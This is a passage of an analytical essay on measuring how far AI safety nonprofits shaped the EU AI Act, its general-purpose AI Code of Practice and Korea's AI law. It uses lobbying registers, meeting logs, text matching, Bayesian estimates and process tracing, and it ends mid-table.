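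A wider comparison fits the idea that AI safety organizations influence particular clauses much more than they influence whether a country has an AI law. The United States and Britain contain the main hubs, but Park lists both among the countries that regulate AI sector by sector, with no general national law. Peru and Vietnam have general AI laws, and few people would credit AI safety organizations with either. But California, where many of the organizations are, has rules aimed specifically at the most advanced models. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, a successor to SB 1047, took effect in January 2026.

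Regulators elsewhere influenced all of these governments. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts two accounts of how AI rules spread. Under the Brussels effect, other countries and global companies adopt EU standards because the EU is a large market and an experienced regulator. Under experimentalist governance, regulators who are unsure what works watch one another and copy selectively, and the EU also learns from others. Crum thinks the second account fits AI better. Korea offers examples of both. Its Act follows the EU's general design with lighter duties, and the ministry plans to revise its guideline on impact assessments once the EU publishes a template. But Korea took the term "high-impact AI" from Canada's failed AI and Data Act.

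Copying breaks the assumption that a group in one country has no effect on another. In the earlier example, A rose by 5 points and B by 3, so the estimated impact was 2 points. Suppose that one of B's points came from copying a rule that the group had won in A. Without the group, B would have risen by only 2, so the group's impact was 3 points in A and 1 in B, a total of twice the estimate. Similarly, a Brussels organization that improved the EU's impact assessment template might change Korean practice too, and a comparison between the EU and Korea would then subtract the Korean change from the organization's estimated impact.

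The baseline trend can also include the effects of earlier advocacy. If it starts from the EU's 2018 expert group, it includes any influence Jaan Tallinn had there. A funder judging a Brussels office that opened in 2023 should leave that influence in the baseline, because Tallinn's work would have happened without the office, but anyone judging the whole AI safety movement should try to remove it.

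### When governments loosen the rules

Since about 2025 several governments have been weakening or delaying AI rules, and an organization's main achievement may be that a rule still exists. The calculation is then:

loss prevented = (q₀ − q₁) × L

The expected loss an organization prevents is (q₀ − q₁)L, where q₀ is the chance that the rule is weakened without the organization, q₁ is the chance with it, and L is the value lost if the rule is weakened. Suppose the EU's duties for general-purpose AI (GPAI) companies are worth 20 units a year, so a two-year pause would lose 40 units. If lobbying cut the chance of a pause from 25% to 15%, it prevented an expected loss of 4 units. If no pause happened, an evaluator who compared the law before and after the lobbying would find no change and might put the impact at zero.

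The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, shows how hard q₀ is to estimate. In 2024 a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for simpler digital rules, and in February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticized the EU's approach at a summit in Paris. Crum writes that by the summer the Commission was considering pausing implementation of the AI Act. More than forty heads of European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both the GPAI duties and those for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties by up to 16 months.

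The Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council had also approved it by the end of that month (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026)). The duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. The amendments also make the law stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people. In October 2026 the Council agreed its position on the rest of the package, which covers data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)), but it still has to settle a text with the Parliament.

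The GPAI duties were not delayed. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Company leaders had asked for a pause, so the threat was real, and safety organizations that defended the duties might count this as a loss prevented. But the Commission's November 2025 proposal already left the dates alone, so if lobbying saved them, it did so earlier, inside the Commission. An internal draft that included the GPAI duties in the delay would be evidence of this. The dates might also have stayed the same without any lobbying, because the duties had started before the Commission made its proposal, and it is harder to suspend a rule that companies already follow than to postpone one that hasn't begun.

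The EU would probably have delayed its high-risk rules even if safety organizations had not been involved. Companies were supposed to show compliance through technical standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Officials would have struggled to enforce the rules without standards describing how to comply. An organization that helped finish the standards sooner might have done more to prevent the delay than one that campaigned against it.

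People also disagree about whether the delay was a loss. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, that the changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has only gained time. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk might also put L fairly low, since most of the delayed duties cover areas like hiring and credit.

A similar dispute began in South Korea in April 2025, when a lawmaker proposed postponing the AI Basic Act's regulatory duties for three years. The National Human Rights Commission objected that September, and the duties took effect on time in January 2026. The commission's objection may not be why the government kept to the schedule. In a plan that Park quotes, the presidential AI council said it had considered a delay but settled for later amendments because of practical constraints, including the need to consult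 parliament. The ministry also set a grace period of at least a year for fines.

Korean lawmakers are now proposing both to loosen and to tighten the Act. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would exempt simple editing from the duty to label AI-made content. Another would let the state designate and manage AI models that threaten national security or public safety. In November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). A funder considering a grant to a Seoul group could ask forecasters before the vote how likely the bill on dangerous models is to pass with the grant and without it, since knowing the result would bias their answers.

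### Would policy have gone the same way without the movement?

Some sceptics think that AI policy would be much the same today if there had never been an AI safety movement. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machine intelligence a familiar idea decades earlier. Once chatbots became impressive, they argue, the United Nations and the Pope would have issued warnings anyway, and companies would have worked on reliability because customers want products that work. The sceptics' example from outside the hubs is Australia, where the nonprofit Good Ancestors campaigned for a national AI safety institute. When the government decided to create one, it emphasized faked pornography and jobs, which suggests that it had its own reasons.

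Defenders reply that the movement staffed government institutes, founded groups that test AI models, and trained people who took lower pay to do this work. They concede that some of this would have happened anyway, but say that some would not have and some would have happened later. The list is an incomplete answer to sceptics because it doesn't show whether these things would have existed without the movement. The point about timing is better, but it requires an estimate of how much later they would have happened. Other critics accept that the movement had a large effect but think it may have been harmful, because early warnings about powerful AI also drew founders and investors into building it.

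The histories of the EU, Japan and South Korea support the sceptics' view that these places would have AI laws anyway. Trade, civil rights, bureaucratic ambition and fear of falling behind explain those laws well enough. The histories support the sceptics less on Article 32 of South Korea's law, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Biden administration used that number in an executive order in October 2023, after a fairly small circle of researchers, many of them in the safety movement, had argued for years for regulating models by the computing power used to train them. Without those researchers, South Korea might still have regulated advanced AI, but probably with a different test and perhaps some years later.

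That argument is about the whole movement, and it gives little evidence that any one organization outside the hubs made a difference. Article 32 might not exist if nobody anywhere had worked on AI safety before 2024, but it almost certainly would even if one small group in Seoul had closed that year.

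## Access: what lobbying registers and meeting logs show

An AI safety group can change a law only if its arguments reach someone who helps decide what the law contains. Access means contact with such people, such as a meeting or an invitation to speak at a hearing, while influence means changing what they decide. Access is easier to check because the EU and several of its member states publish records of lobbying. Kergueno (2025) analyses these records in *New data, more corporate access?*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, and cautions that access is not the same as influence on legislation.

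### What the EU publishes

The EU Transparency Register is a public database of organizations that try to influence EU policy. Each organization lists its goals, the laws it hopes to affect, the people who work on them and some of its finances. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026) counted 17,269 registered organizations in late April 2026. Registration is voluntary, but the EU institutions require it for certain contacts (EU Transparency Register, *Guidelines*). Under these rules, lobbying includes publishing research or open letters to influence policy, so a think tank can belong in the register without ever asking for a meeting.

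According to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), organizations supply all the information in the EU lobbying register themselves, except for data on Commission meetings and Parliament access badges. Companies have to estimate their yearly lobbying costs, but groups that represent no commercial interests give their total budget and large donors instead. As a result, nobody can work out from the register what most AI safety nonprofits spend on influencing the EU. In a 2024 audit, the European Court of Auditors found that 1,207 of 3,529 registered NGOs were exempt from disclosing their funding because they had declared that they represented only their own or their members' interests.

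The European Commission publishes its own record of meetings with lobbyists. Until the end of 2024, it covered only commissioners, their personal staff (known as cabinets) and the directors-general who run departments. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* extended it from January 2025 to all management staff, down to heads of unit. These officials may meet lobbyists only if they are registered. They must publish the date, place, participants and subject of each meeting, along with minutes, within two weeks.

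The change came after the AI Act was negotiated, so if a nonprofit spent 2022 talking to the heads of unit who handled the Act, there would be no Commission record of it. The rule still doesn't cover officials below head of unit, who include most of the technical specialists in the AI Office.

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) declare their own meetings. Before November 2023, only committee chairs and the MEPs responsible for a particular bill (rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs) had to do so. The Parliament then voted 505 to 93 to extend the duty to all MEPs (European Parliament, *EP Rules of Procedure*, 2023). It covers scheduled meetings with lobbyists about parliamentary business, including those that assistants attend on an MEP's behalf. The code of conduct (European Parliament, 2023) lets MEPs keep a meeting confidential for compelling reasons. Rapporteurs must also list everyone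 who gave them input on a bill, which can reveal a group that sent a paper but never came to a meeting.

The largest gap in the EU's records is the Council. Member states have promised that their ambassadors and deputy ambassadors to the EU will meet only registered lobbyists and publish those meetings. The promise applies only while their country chairs the Council and during the six months before. At other times, a group can persuade a national government to change its position without leaving a trace in the EU's records. Chance conversations, emails and unscheduled phone calls also go unrecorded.

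### What particular organizations declare

On 23 September 2024, The Future Society's entry in the EU register named four people who together spent the equivalent of two full-time jobs on EU AI policy. Its total budget for 2023 was €1.99 million, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a page from a database that two campaign groups run. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) contributed €365,000 of that, so some of The Future Society's access is also due to FLI's money.

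LobbyFacts lists seven high-level Commission meetings for The Future Society. Two of the entries, both about strategic foresight, are probably the same meeting, since they have the same date and official and LobbyFacts warns of duplicates. The other five meetings were about the AI Act. Three took place in October and November 2023, one in March 2024 and one in June 2024. Four of these five were with one official, Werner Stengg.

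FLI also appears in the lobbying register of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag. In Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2023), it declared two lobbyists and spending of between €20,001 and €30,000 on lobbying in Germany in 2022. For 2025 it declared no spending and no staff time, according to Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), an entry dated 30 June 2026. The same entry, however, lists three lobbyists and describes occasional events and direct meetings with politicians. Either FLI did almost none of this in 2025 or it did not count the money and staff time involved. It received about €38.5 million in donations that year, so it could have afforded to spend more.

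Smaller groups are easier to find in MEPs' logs. Axel Voss, a German MEP who worked on the AI Act, has declared meetings with SaferAI and Pour Demain's Brussels office since 2024. The website mpoftheweek, which reorganizes the Parliament's data, lists both groups alongside Meta, Netflix and Sony.

Large technology companies spend far more. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) gives declared yearly EU lobbying budgets of more than €10 million for Meta, €9 million for Amazon and €8 million for Apple. Meta's is over five times what The Future Society had for all its work in 2023. The whole technology sector declares €73 million, according to Daniel Freund (2026), a Green MEP. The AI Act still included duties for GPAI companies, though they might have been stricter without spending on this scale.

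### Whom the Commission and MEPs meet

The present Commission took office in December 2024 and had logged 27,523 meetings by late April 2026, more than the previous Commission logged in its whole term. Much of the increase comes from the wider disclosure rule. Kergueno's data also count a meeting once for every organization that attended. An AI safety group with three logged meetings in 2023 and ten in 2025 may therefore have had no more access in the second year.

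Access to the Commission is concentrated, with 500 organizations accounting for 47% of its meetings. Of the 100 organizations with the most meetings, 84 represent corporate interests. NGOs make up 27% of the register but have only 16% of the meetings. AI is a small part of what lobbyists discuss. Kergueno found that 492 of 5,813 meetings in the Commission's first four months mentioned any digital subject.

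Cabinets had to publish their meetings under both the old and the new rules, so their figures are easier to compare over time. NGOs' share of cabinet meetings fell from 22% under the previous Commission to 16%, according to an analysis by the news service Table.Media, cited in The Good Lobby (2026). Individual companies had 40% and trade associations 29%. The Good Lobby, which helps nonprofits with advocacy, attributes the change to the Commission's shift from environmental policy towards competitiveness. An AI safety group may therefore have lost meetings after 2024 even if its work was as good as before.

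MEPs have declared even more meetings, 63,518 between mid-2024 and April 2026, but their logs are less reliable. In the first year of the current Parliament, 88 MEPs, more than a tenth of the total, declared none (The Good Lobby, 2025). Many others give vague subjects, such as an "exchange of views". One entry from the office of the Estonian MEP Marina Kaljurand has only the word "Digital".

MEPs also vary in how they write organizations' names, and only slightly more than half consistently use the official ones. The European Parliament's search page warns that searching by register number will miss some meetings. This affects the records of two MEPs who lead the Parliament's monitoring of the AI Act. Only 49% of Michael McNamara's 187 declared meetings have a counterpart in the register, according to mpoftheweek's *Michael MCNAMARA* (2026). For Brando Benifei, the figure is 70% of 199, according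 to mpoftheweek's *Brando BENIFEI* (2026). Some of the unmatched meetings may be with groups that never registered. Anyone counting a nonprofit's meetings should search for its abbreviations and likely misspellings as well as its official name.

### Recording an aim before the decision

The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes the AI Act as a historic milestone that the institute helped shape through years of policy work. To test this claim, an evaluator needs to know what the institute wanted before the result was known. An organization that describes its aims afterwards can, even unintentionally, choose the ones it achieved.

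Germany's register can help with this. Since January 2022, lobbyists who deal with the Bundestag or the federal government have had to register, with fines of up to €50,000 for deliberate violations. They can describe what they want from a particular law, and each version of the description has a date and time.

In July 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, FLI's entry named the Act but gave no position on it. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024) records that FLI stated its aim, the regulation of GPAI models, on 26 June 2024. By then the EU had adopted the Act with a chapter on GPAI, so the match between the aim and the law is weak evidence even of preference attainment.

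A year later FLI used the same file number for a new demand. In the version of 30 June 2025, Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), FLI asks for the GPAI Code of Practice to require testing by qualified, independent third parties. This aim was on record shortly before the final Code appeared in July, but earlier drafts were already public, so FLI could have had a good idea of what the final text would contain.

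FLI's aim on autonomous weapons is a clearer case. In June 2024 it declared that it wanted a new international agreement on them, according to Lobbyregister's *Internationales abkommen zu Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2024). Two years later it was still asking Germany to start negotiations on a treaty. If Germany does so, the 2024 entry will show that FLI chose the aim beforehand, but showing that FLI made a difference would take further evidence.

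The KIRA Center in Berlin also has an entry on the AI Act, according to which it argued for bringing general-purpose AI under the Act and for binding transparency and evaluation duties on the companies that provide it. The entry dates from April 2024, four months after negotiators agreed on a text with such duties. KIRA may well have made these arguments before the agreement, but the entry doesn't show whether it did.

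For FLI, an old newsletter is better evidence than the register. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, spoke by video at a parliamentary hearing on the AI Act on 21 March 2022. He asked for general-purpose systems to meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft at the time suggested exempting such systems altogether. FLI made this specific request more than a year and a half before the deal, when success was far from certain. The final Act gave general-purpose AI models their own duties, so FLI got the broad change it wanted, though not in the form Tegmark had proposed.

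### From meetings to influence

Recorded meetings are evidence of influence only if influential groups have them more often than other groups do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of influence after seeing the record = odds before × P(record | influence) ÷ P(record | no influence)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a nonprofit changed a clause, and then finds five or more meetings with the officials in charge. If 60% of groups that change a clause have that many meetings, and so do 40% of groups that change nothing, the chance of influence rises only to about 14%. If the evaluator finds fewer than five, it falls to about 7%. These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to think the real rates for the two kinds of group are also fairly close.

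Officials may invite people who already agree with them to get arguments for a decision they have made. They may also meet a decision's opponents to show that the process was fair. A company that dislikes a draft has more reason to ask for meetings than one that likes it, so a long list of meetings can be a sign that a company is losing.

The dates of The Future Society's meetings narrow down what it could have achieved through them. Three took place in the weeks before the December 2023 deal, so they could have affected the final negotiations. They can't explain why the Act covers general-purpose AI, because the Parliament and the Council had each already added it to their versions. Any earlier influence must have come through contacts that aren't on the list. The two meetings in 2024 came after the deal, but they could have affected how the Commission set up the AI Office, which was the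 subject of the March meeting.

A short list of meetings is also poor evidence that a group had no influence. Under both the register's rules and the Commission's, experts who answer a direct request from officials for facts or advice are not lobbying. If an official asks an AI safety researcher how to word a testing requirement and copies the answer into a draft, there may be no entry, whereas a lobbyist's meeting with a head of unit is logged even if it has no effect. The exemption for experts affects AI safety groups more than most, because technical knowledge is often the main thing they have to offer.

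Other routes to influence are just as hard to see in registers and meeting logs. These records may have no entry for an expert in one of the Code of Practice's working groups, and they don't show that an official learned about AI safety in a training programme before joining the Commission. KIRA reports that it urged the German government to approve the AI Act in the Council. Its evidence is in the German register, so someone who checked only the EU's records would miss it.

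Meeting minutes are more useful than meeting counts because an evaluator can use them to check whether a nonprofit asked for a change before it appeared in a draft. The European Commission now requires minutes that include the main points raised and the positions expressed. For meetings before 2025, anyone can request emails and briefing notes under the EU's law on access to documents.

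## Shared wording between submissions and final rules

Minutes can show that a nonprofit asked for a change, but the case for influence is much stronger if the change then appears in a law in the nonprofit's own words. Text reuse is wording in a law or code that matches wording an outside group submitted earlier. In 2013, journalists and privacy campaigners built LobbyPlag, a website that compared lobbyists' papers with amendments to the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and showed that some MEPs had copied whole passages.

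### How to compare the texts

An evaluator first collects the submissions, every draft and the final text, with their dates, and splits them into sentences or clauses. Two long documents on the same subject will always share some vocabulary, so the evaluator learns little from comparing them whole.

The simplest test is to look for runs of words that appear in both the submission and the final rule. Suppose a nonprofit in Vienna wants AI companies to "rehearse the withdrawal of a deployed model at least once a year". Those twelve words contain eight overlapping five-word runs. If the drafters copy the phrase but change "deployed" to "released", three of the eight runs remain, enough to flag the passage for a person to read. A full paraphrase leaves none, so to catch paraphrases the evaluator can have a language model turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages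 with similar meanings. This method finds more reworded ideas, but also more false matches.

The next step is to discount common phrases. A standard way is to give each phrase a weight:

weight = log₁₀(N ÷ n)

N is the number of documents in a comparison set, and n is the number of those that contain the phrase. The set should include older laws, company policies and other groups' submissions. If only one document in 1,000 contains the Vienna phrase, its weight is 3. If 400 contain "appropriate technical and organizational measures", its weight is 0.4. Drafts also develop their own stock phrases. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft of the GPAI Code of Practice.

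Finally, the evaluator checks that the group submitted the phrase before the drafters used it, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how strong the evidence is. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 5% probability that the drafters used the Vienna paper. If they used it, the phrase about rehearsals has a 50% chance of reaching the next draft, and if they didn't, a 0.1% chance. Finding the phrase raises the probability to about 96%. The stock phrase has a 60% chance of appearing either way, so finding it leaves the probability at 5%.

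The high figure depends on the phrase having no other likely source. If British government guidance already contained it, drafters who had never seen the Vienna paper might have taken it from there. If the chance of that is 10% instead of 0.1%, the match raises the probability only to 21%.

Even proof that the drafters copied a nonprofit's submission doesn't establish what they would have required without it. If there was an 80% chance that they would have required yearly rehearsals anyway, using different wording, the nonprofit's counterfactual impact is a fifth of the rule's value, plus any benefit from better wording.

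### What researchers have found

A match between a submission and the final rule is stronger evidence of influence where most requests fail. *War of Words* (Kristof, Grossglauser and Thiran, 2020) estimated how often amendments succeed in the European Parliament. It compared 237,177 amendments from 2009 to 2019 with the Commission's proposals word by word and identified 449,493 separate edits. The Parliament doesn't publish committee votes on each edit, so the paper counted an edit as accepted if it appeared in the committee's report. By that measure, committees accepted 38% of edits in the first five years and 26% in the next five. The rate was 97% for a law on transportable pressure equipment and 9% for GDPR.

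They also built a model of which edits win:

chance that an edit succeeds = exp(s) ÷ (sum of exp(s) over all competing edits + exp(d))

Here s is the combined strength of the MEPs who signed the edit, and d is the law's resistance to change. If two rival edits each have strength 0 and d is 1, each has a 21% chance of success, and the Commission's text has a 58% chance of surviving. An evaluator could compare how often a group's amendments succeed with the model's prediction for the MEPs who tabled them. That prediction is an imperfect baseline, because an MEP's strength score already includes any help from lobbyists.

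*War of Words* doesn't link edits to lobbyists' papers, and *War of Words II* (Kristof, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that doing so by exact wording would be hard. It found that about half of the insertions were seven words or shorter, and many people can independently ask for the same short edit, such as replacing "should" with "shall".

Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, matched texts by meaning instead. They downloaded 766,437 PDF files from the websites of trade associations, unions and NGOs, kept the English ones, and picked out 48,970 position papers from 2,558 organizations. A language model summarized each paper and the 51,432 speeches made in the Parliament between 2014 and 2019, and rewrote about 89,000 amendments as sentences that a lobby might put in a position paper. They then scored each pair of MEP and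 lobby by the similarity of the pair's two closest texts.

Nobody has a list of true links between MEPs and lobbies, so the researchers tested their scores against retweets and declared meetings. The best versions ranked a linked pair above an unlinked one 76% of the time for retweets and 78% for meetings, compared with 50% for guessing. But multiplying the number of an MEP's amendments by the number of a lobby's papers, without reading any of them, gave 72% for meetings. Much of the scores' apparent accuracy may therefore come from more active MEPs and lobbies being more likely to meet.

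False matches are also a problem when true links are rare. Only 8,754 of roughly 1.1 million possible pairs had a retweet link. At the cutoff the researchers chose, the method found about a third of these links and also flagged 5% of the pairs without one. At those rates, about 19 in 20 flagged pairs would have no retweet link, though many of them may still have agreed on something.

Matching texts by meaning can pair opponents. A speech in favour of the Privacy Shield, a deal on sending data to the United States, scored 0.904 out of 1 for similarity with a paper against it, almost as high as the 0.916 for a speech and a paper that agreed about pensions. The researchers added a second model to screen out contradictions, and they treat a match only as a sign of shared views, which may or may not result from influence.

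American rulemaking leaves a fuller record, because federal agencies publish a proposal, collect comments and must answer the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026 and used language models to match claims in them to provisions in the final rules. Among comments matched to provisions that agencies had modified, agencies took wording directly from 10.8% and paraphrased another 12%. For provisions that agencies had added, the figures were 26% and 32%. Blinded human reviewers upheld 80% of the direct matches they checked.

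The agencies' replies support these labels. Agencies took up the wording of 74% of the comments they said they agreed with, and 2.6% of those they said they disagreed with. But these rates cover only provisions that changed, so an ordinary comment has a lower chance of success. If several companies ask for the same words, each counts as a success, even if the agency would have acted on any one of their letters alone.

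Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the EU's AI Act or the Code of Practice. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) uses 857 submissions to the Commission's consultations between February 2020 and April 2021 to test how well language models measure the submitters' concerns about safety and rights. It checks the models against survey answers that came with 348 of the submissions. These submissions could also be a starting point for comparing early requests with the text of the Act. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence on AI rules. Their method records what journalists noticed and can't trace a phrase to its author.

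### How experts drafted the Code of Practice

Text matching is hard to apply to the GPAI Code because many people commented on it and most of their comments are not public. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, thirteen independent experts led the drafting over eleven months, with more than 1,000 participants. They divided the work among four groups. One handled transparency and copyright, and the other three handled risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance for the most advanced models.

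The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, as the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records. The third followed on 11 March 2025, and participants had until 30 March to comment, according to *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups. The final Code came out in July, with no official public draft after the third.

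Submissions arrived before and after each draft. The experts had nearly 430 consultation responses when they wrote the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and they received another 354 through a survey about it. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they warned that they might not have got to the passages they had left unchanged, and that a suggestion they had accepted might not reach the final text. A group that claims credit for a change in the second draft therefore needs to show that the change stayed in the final text.

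The drafts are public, but no complete public collection of the submissions exists. Some groups posted their own, including ACT (2024), an association of app developers, whose response to the first draft has a contribution number and a time stamp that make it possible to check the date. Germany's lobbying register contains some others. The submissions of SaferAI and The Future Society are hard to find, if they are public at all. Participants also spoke in workshops, and SaferAI's founder said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), that more than ten of these were for AI companies.

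These gaps make it hard to tell whether a phrase is rare. A sentence that appears in only one published submission might also be in many unpublished ones. The groups that publish are likely to be those that want recognition, so researchers who search public documents will tend to credit them with ideas that quieter participants also had.

Several participants have assessed how far their own recommendations were adopted. The European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM Europe TPC, reported that the second draft included eight of its twelve recommendations, a preference attainment of 67%. The committee made them in response to the first draft, so they preceded the second, but other groups may have asked for the same eight things. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, writes in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that the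 final Code reflects most of its recommendations. Without a list of those recommendations and their dates, readers can't check whether they match the Code, let alone whether they influenced it.

Participants did not always get what they wanted. CAIDP belonged to three of the working groups and still complained that the third draft had moved away from the spirit of the Act. CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft left risks to fundamental rights out of its selected list of systemic risks.

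### Risk modelling, from the first draft to the last

SaferAI specializes in risk modelling, which means setting out, step by step, how an AI model could cause serious harm. The final Code requires companies to do this, and Campos thinks it will make their safety tests much more concrete. If SaferAI influenced the Code's wording, the risk modelling requirement is a natural place to look for evidence.

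The first draft required companies to identify "the pathways by which" developing and deploying a model could produce a risk, and how probable each pathway was. The final definition of risk modelling includes "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialize", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The passages express the same idea, but the longest sequence of words they share is "systemic risk", a term from the Act. A search for shared five-word sequences would not match these two versions of the same rule, so it could easily miss SaferAI's influence too.

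The pathways were already in the first draft, so the idea can't have come from SaferAI's comments on the drafts. SaferAI could have suggested it in the earlier consultation, or later helped turn it into a separate requirement with its own definition. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who wrote the AI Frontiers article, mentions contributing feedback but doesn't say what it contained.

SaferAI and the Code's experts also had sources in common. Campos notes that industries as different as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals manage risk through much the same steps, and that the Code builds on this tradition. SaferAI had published a framework that combined the same tradition with the practices of AI companies. The first draft also lists the G7's code of conduct and the safety commitments that AI companies made in 2024 among its sources. Two texts that draw on the same sources can match even if neither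 author has read the other's work. Language models may make this more common, since two groups that draft their comments with the same model can end up with the same phrase.

Campos says the Code has largely improved on SaferAI's framework, which would be true whether the experts built on it or reached similar conclusions separately. The Code would probably have required some form of risk modelling even without SaferAI, since the idea was there from the first draft and had several possible sources. SaferAI is more likely to have changed the details, and the best evidence of that would be its consultation response and the experts' notes from between the drafts.

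FLI's June 2025 request in the German lobbying register for tests by qualified, independent third parties concerns a different provision. The final Code's requirement for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" looks similar, but the June entry can't be the source of the idea. Seven months earlier, the first draft had already called for independent expert testing before deployment, with the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as examples. FLI may have asked for this earlier in another document, and it may also have helped keep the requirement when industry wanted outside assessment to be voluntary.

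### When the drafter is also an advocate

Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center in Berlin was a vice-chair of the working group on technical safeguards. KIRA had called for binding evaluation duties, but any resemblance between its papers and the Code could come from Privitera's own drafting rather than from a submission. The same problem applies to GovAI, a British research institute, because Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the governance group.

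An evaluator of KIRA would have to ask who else might have become vice-chair and what that person would have written. The experts served as individuals, so it is also unclear how much of Privitera's work KIRA should count as its own. The working group's chair was Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, and its other vice-chair, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded Britain's AI Safety Institute. With those two, the group would probably have taken advanced AI risks seriously even without Privitera. Privitera may still have changed particular provisions, but showing that would require knowing who proposed what inside the group.

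### Deletions and translations

Companies often want a rule removed, and if they succeed, the final text has no wording to match with their submissions. The first draft committed companies to set up whistleblowing channels and give whistleblowers appropriate protection. According to Campos, that protection was in three drafts but not the final one, which kept a weaker passage on safety culture. He suspects pressure from one of the biggest companies but isn't sure, and he mentions that the EU already has a separate whistleblower law, which the experts may have considered sufficient.

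To find such changes, an evaluator has to list what disappeared between drafts and then look for submissions that asked for its removal. This is difficult for the Code because no draft was made public between March and July 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether a change came before or after a given meeting or letter. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of MEPs alleged the Commission had allowed last-minute removals on public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. The lack of public drafts could also hide a nonprofit's success in defending a provision that the experts had planned to cut.

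Language is a particular problem for organizations in continental Europe. Suresh and colleagues discarded more than half of their files because they weren't in English. A French submission from CeSIA in Paris would share almost no word sequences with an English draft, even if the drafters had adopted every point. Translating the texts before comparing them, or using a model that compares meaning across languages, reduces the problem. Neither helps if CeSIA persuades a French official in conversation and the official then writes to Brussels in English.

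## Tracing a decision step by step: general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

Process tracing tests a causal claim about one case by looking for the evidence that each step should have left. A conversation that leaves no shared wording may still leave a calendar entry, a briefing note or a sudden change in a government's position. The method suits a law like the AI Act, which the EU passed once, in circumstances that nobody can repeat.

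The claim to test here is that AI safety groups brought general-purpose AI (GPAI) into the Act. An evaluator starts by writing the claim out as a chain:

1. A safety group asked for rules on GPAI before officials had decided to write any.
2. The request reached the people who were drafting the law.
3. They changed the draft because of it.
4. The change lasted until the final Act.

The story is true only if every link in it is true. If each of four links has a 70% chance of being true given the links before it, the whole story has a 24% chance, so it can sound plausible at every step and still probably be false.

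The evaluator then lists rival explanations and works out what each predicts. For GPAI, the rivals are the release of ChatGPT, pressure from other campaign groups, advice from academics, and the legislators' own views. Lobbying by companies could explain why the rules became narrower. If ChatGPT brought GPAI into the Act, no draft from before its release should cover GPAI. If officials thought of covering GPAI themselves, their notes should discuss the issue before any group wrote to them about it.

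### Four tests

In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests that evidence can provide for a claim. They differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio.

A straw in the wind is evidence that is only slightly more likely if the claim is true, such as a meeting between a nonprofit and an official. A hoop test checks for something that must exist if the claim is true. A group that caused a change must have asked for something like it beforehand, so if its first request came after the draft, the claim is false. An earlier request proves little, because groups ask for many things.

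A smoking gun is evidence that would be unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as an email in which an official thanks a group for persuading the minister. Failing to find one barely weakens the claim, since officials seldom write such emails. A doubly decisive test would settle the question either way, and a complete set of the drafters' notes, with the reason for every change, could provide one.

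The table starts from a 20% probability that the claim is true. The chances in the second and third columns are invented.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
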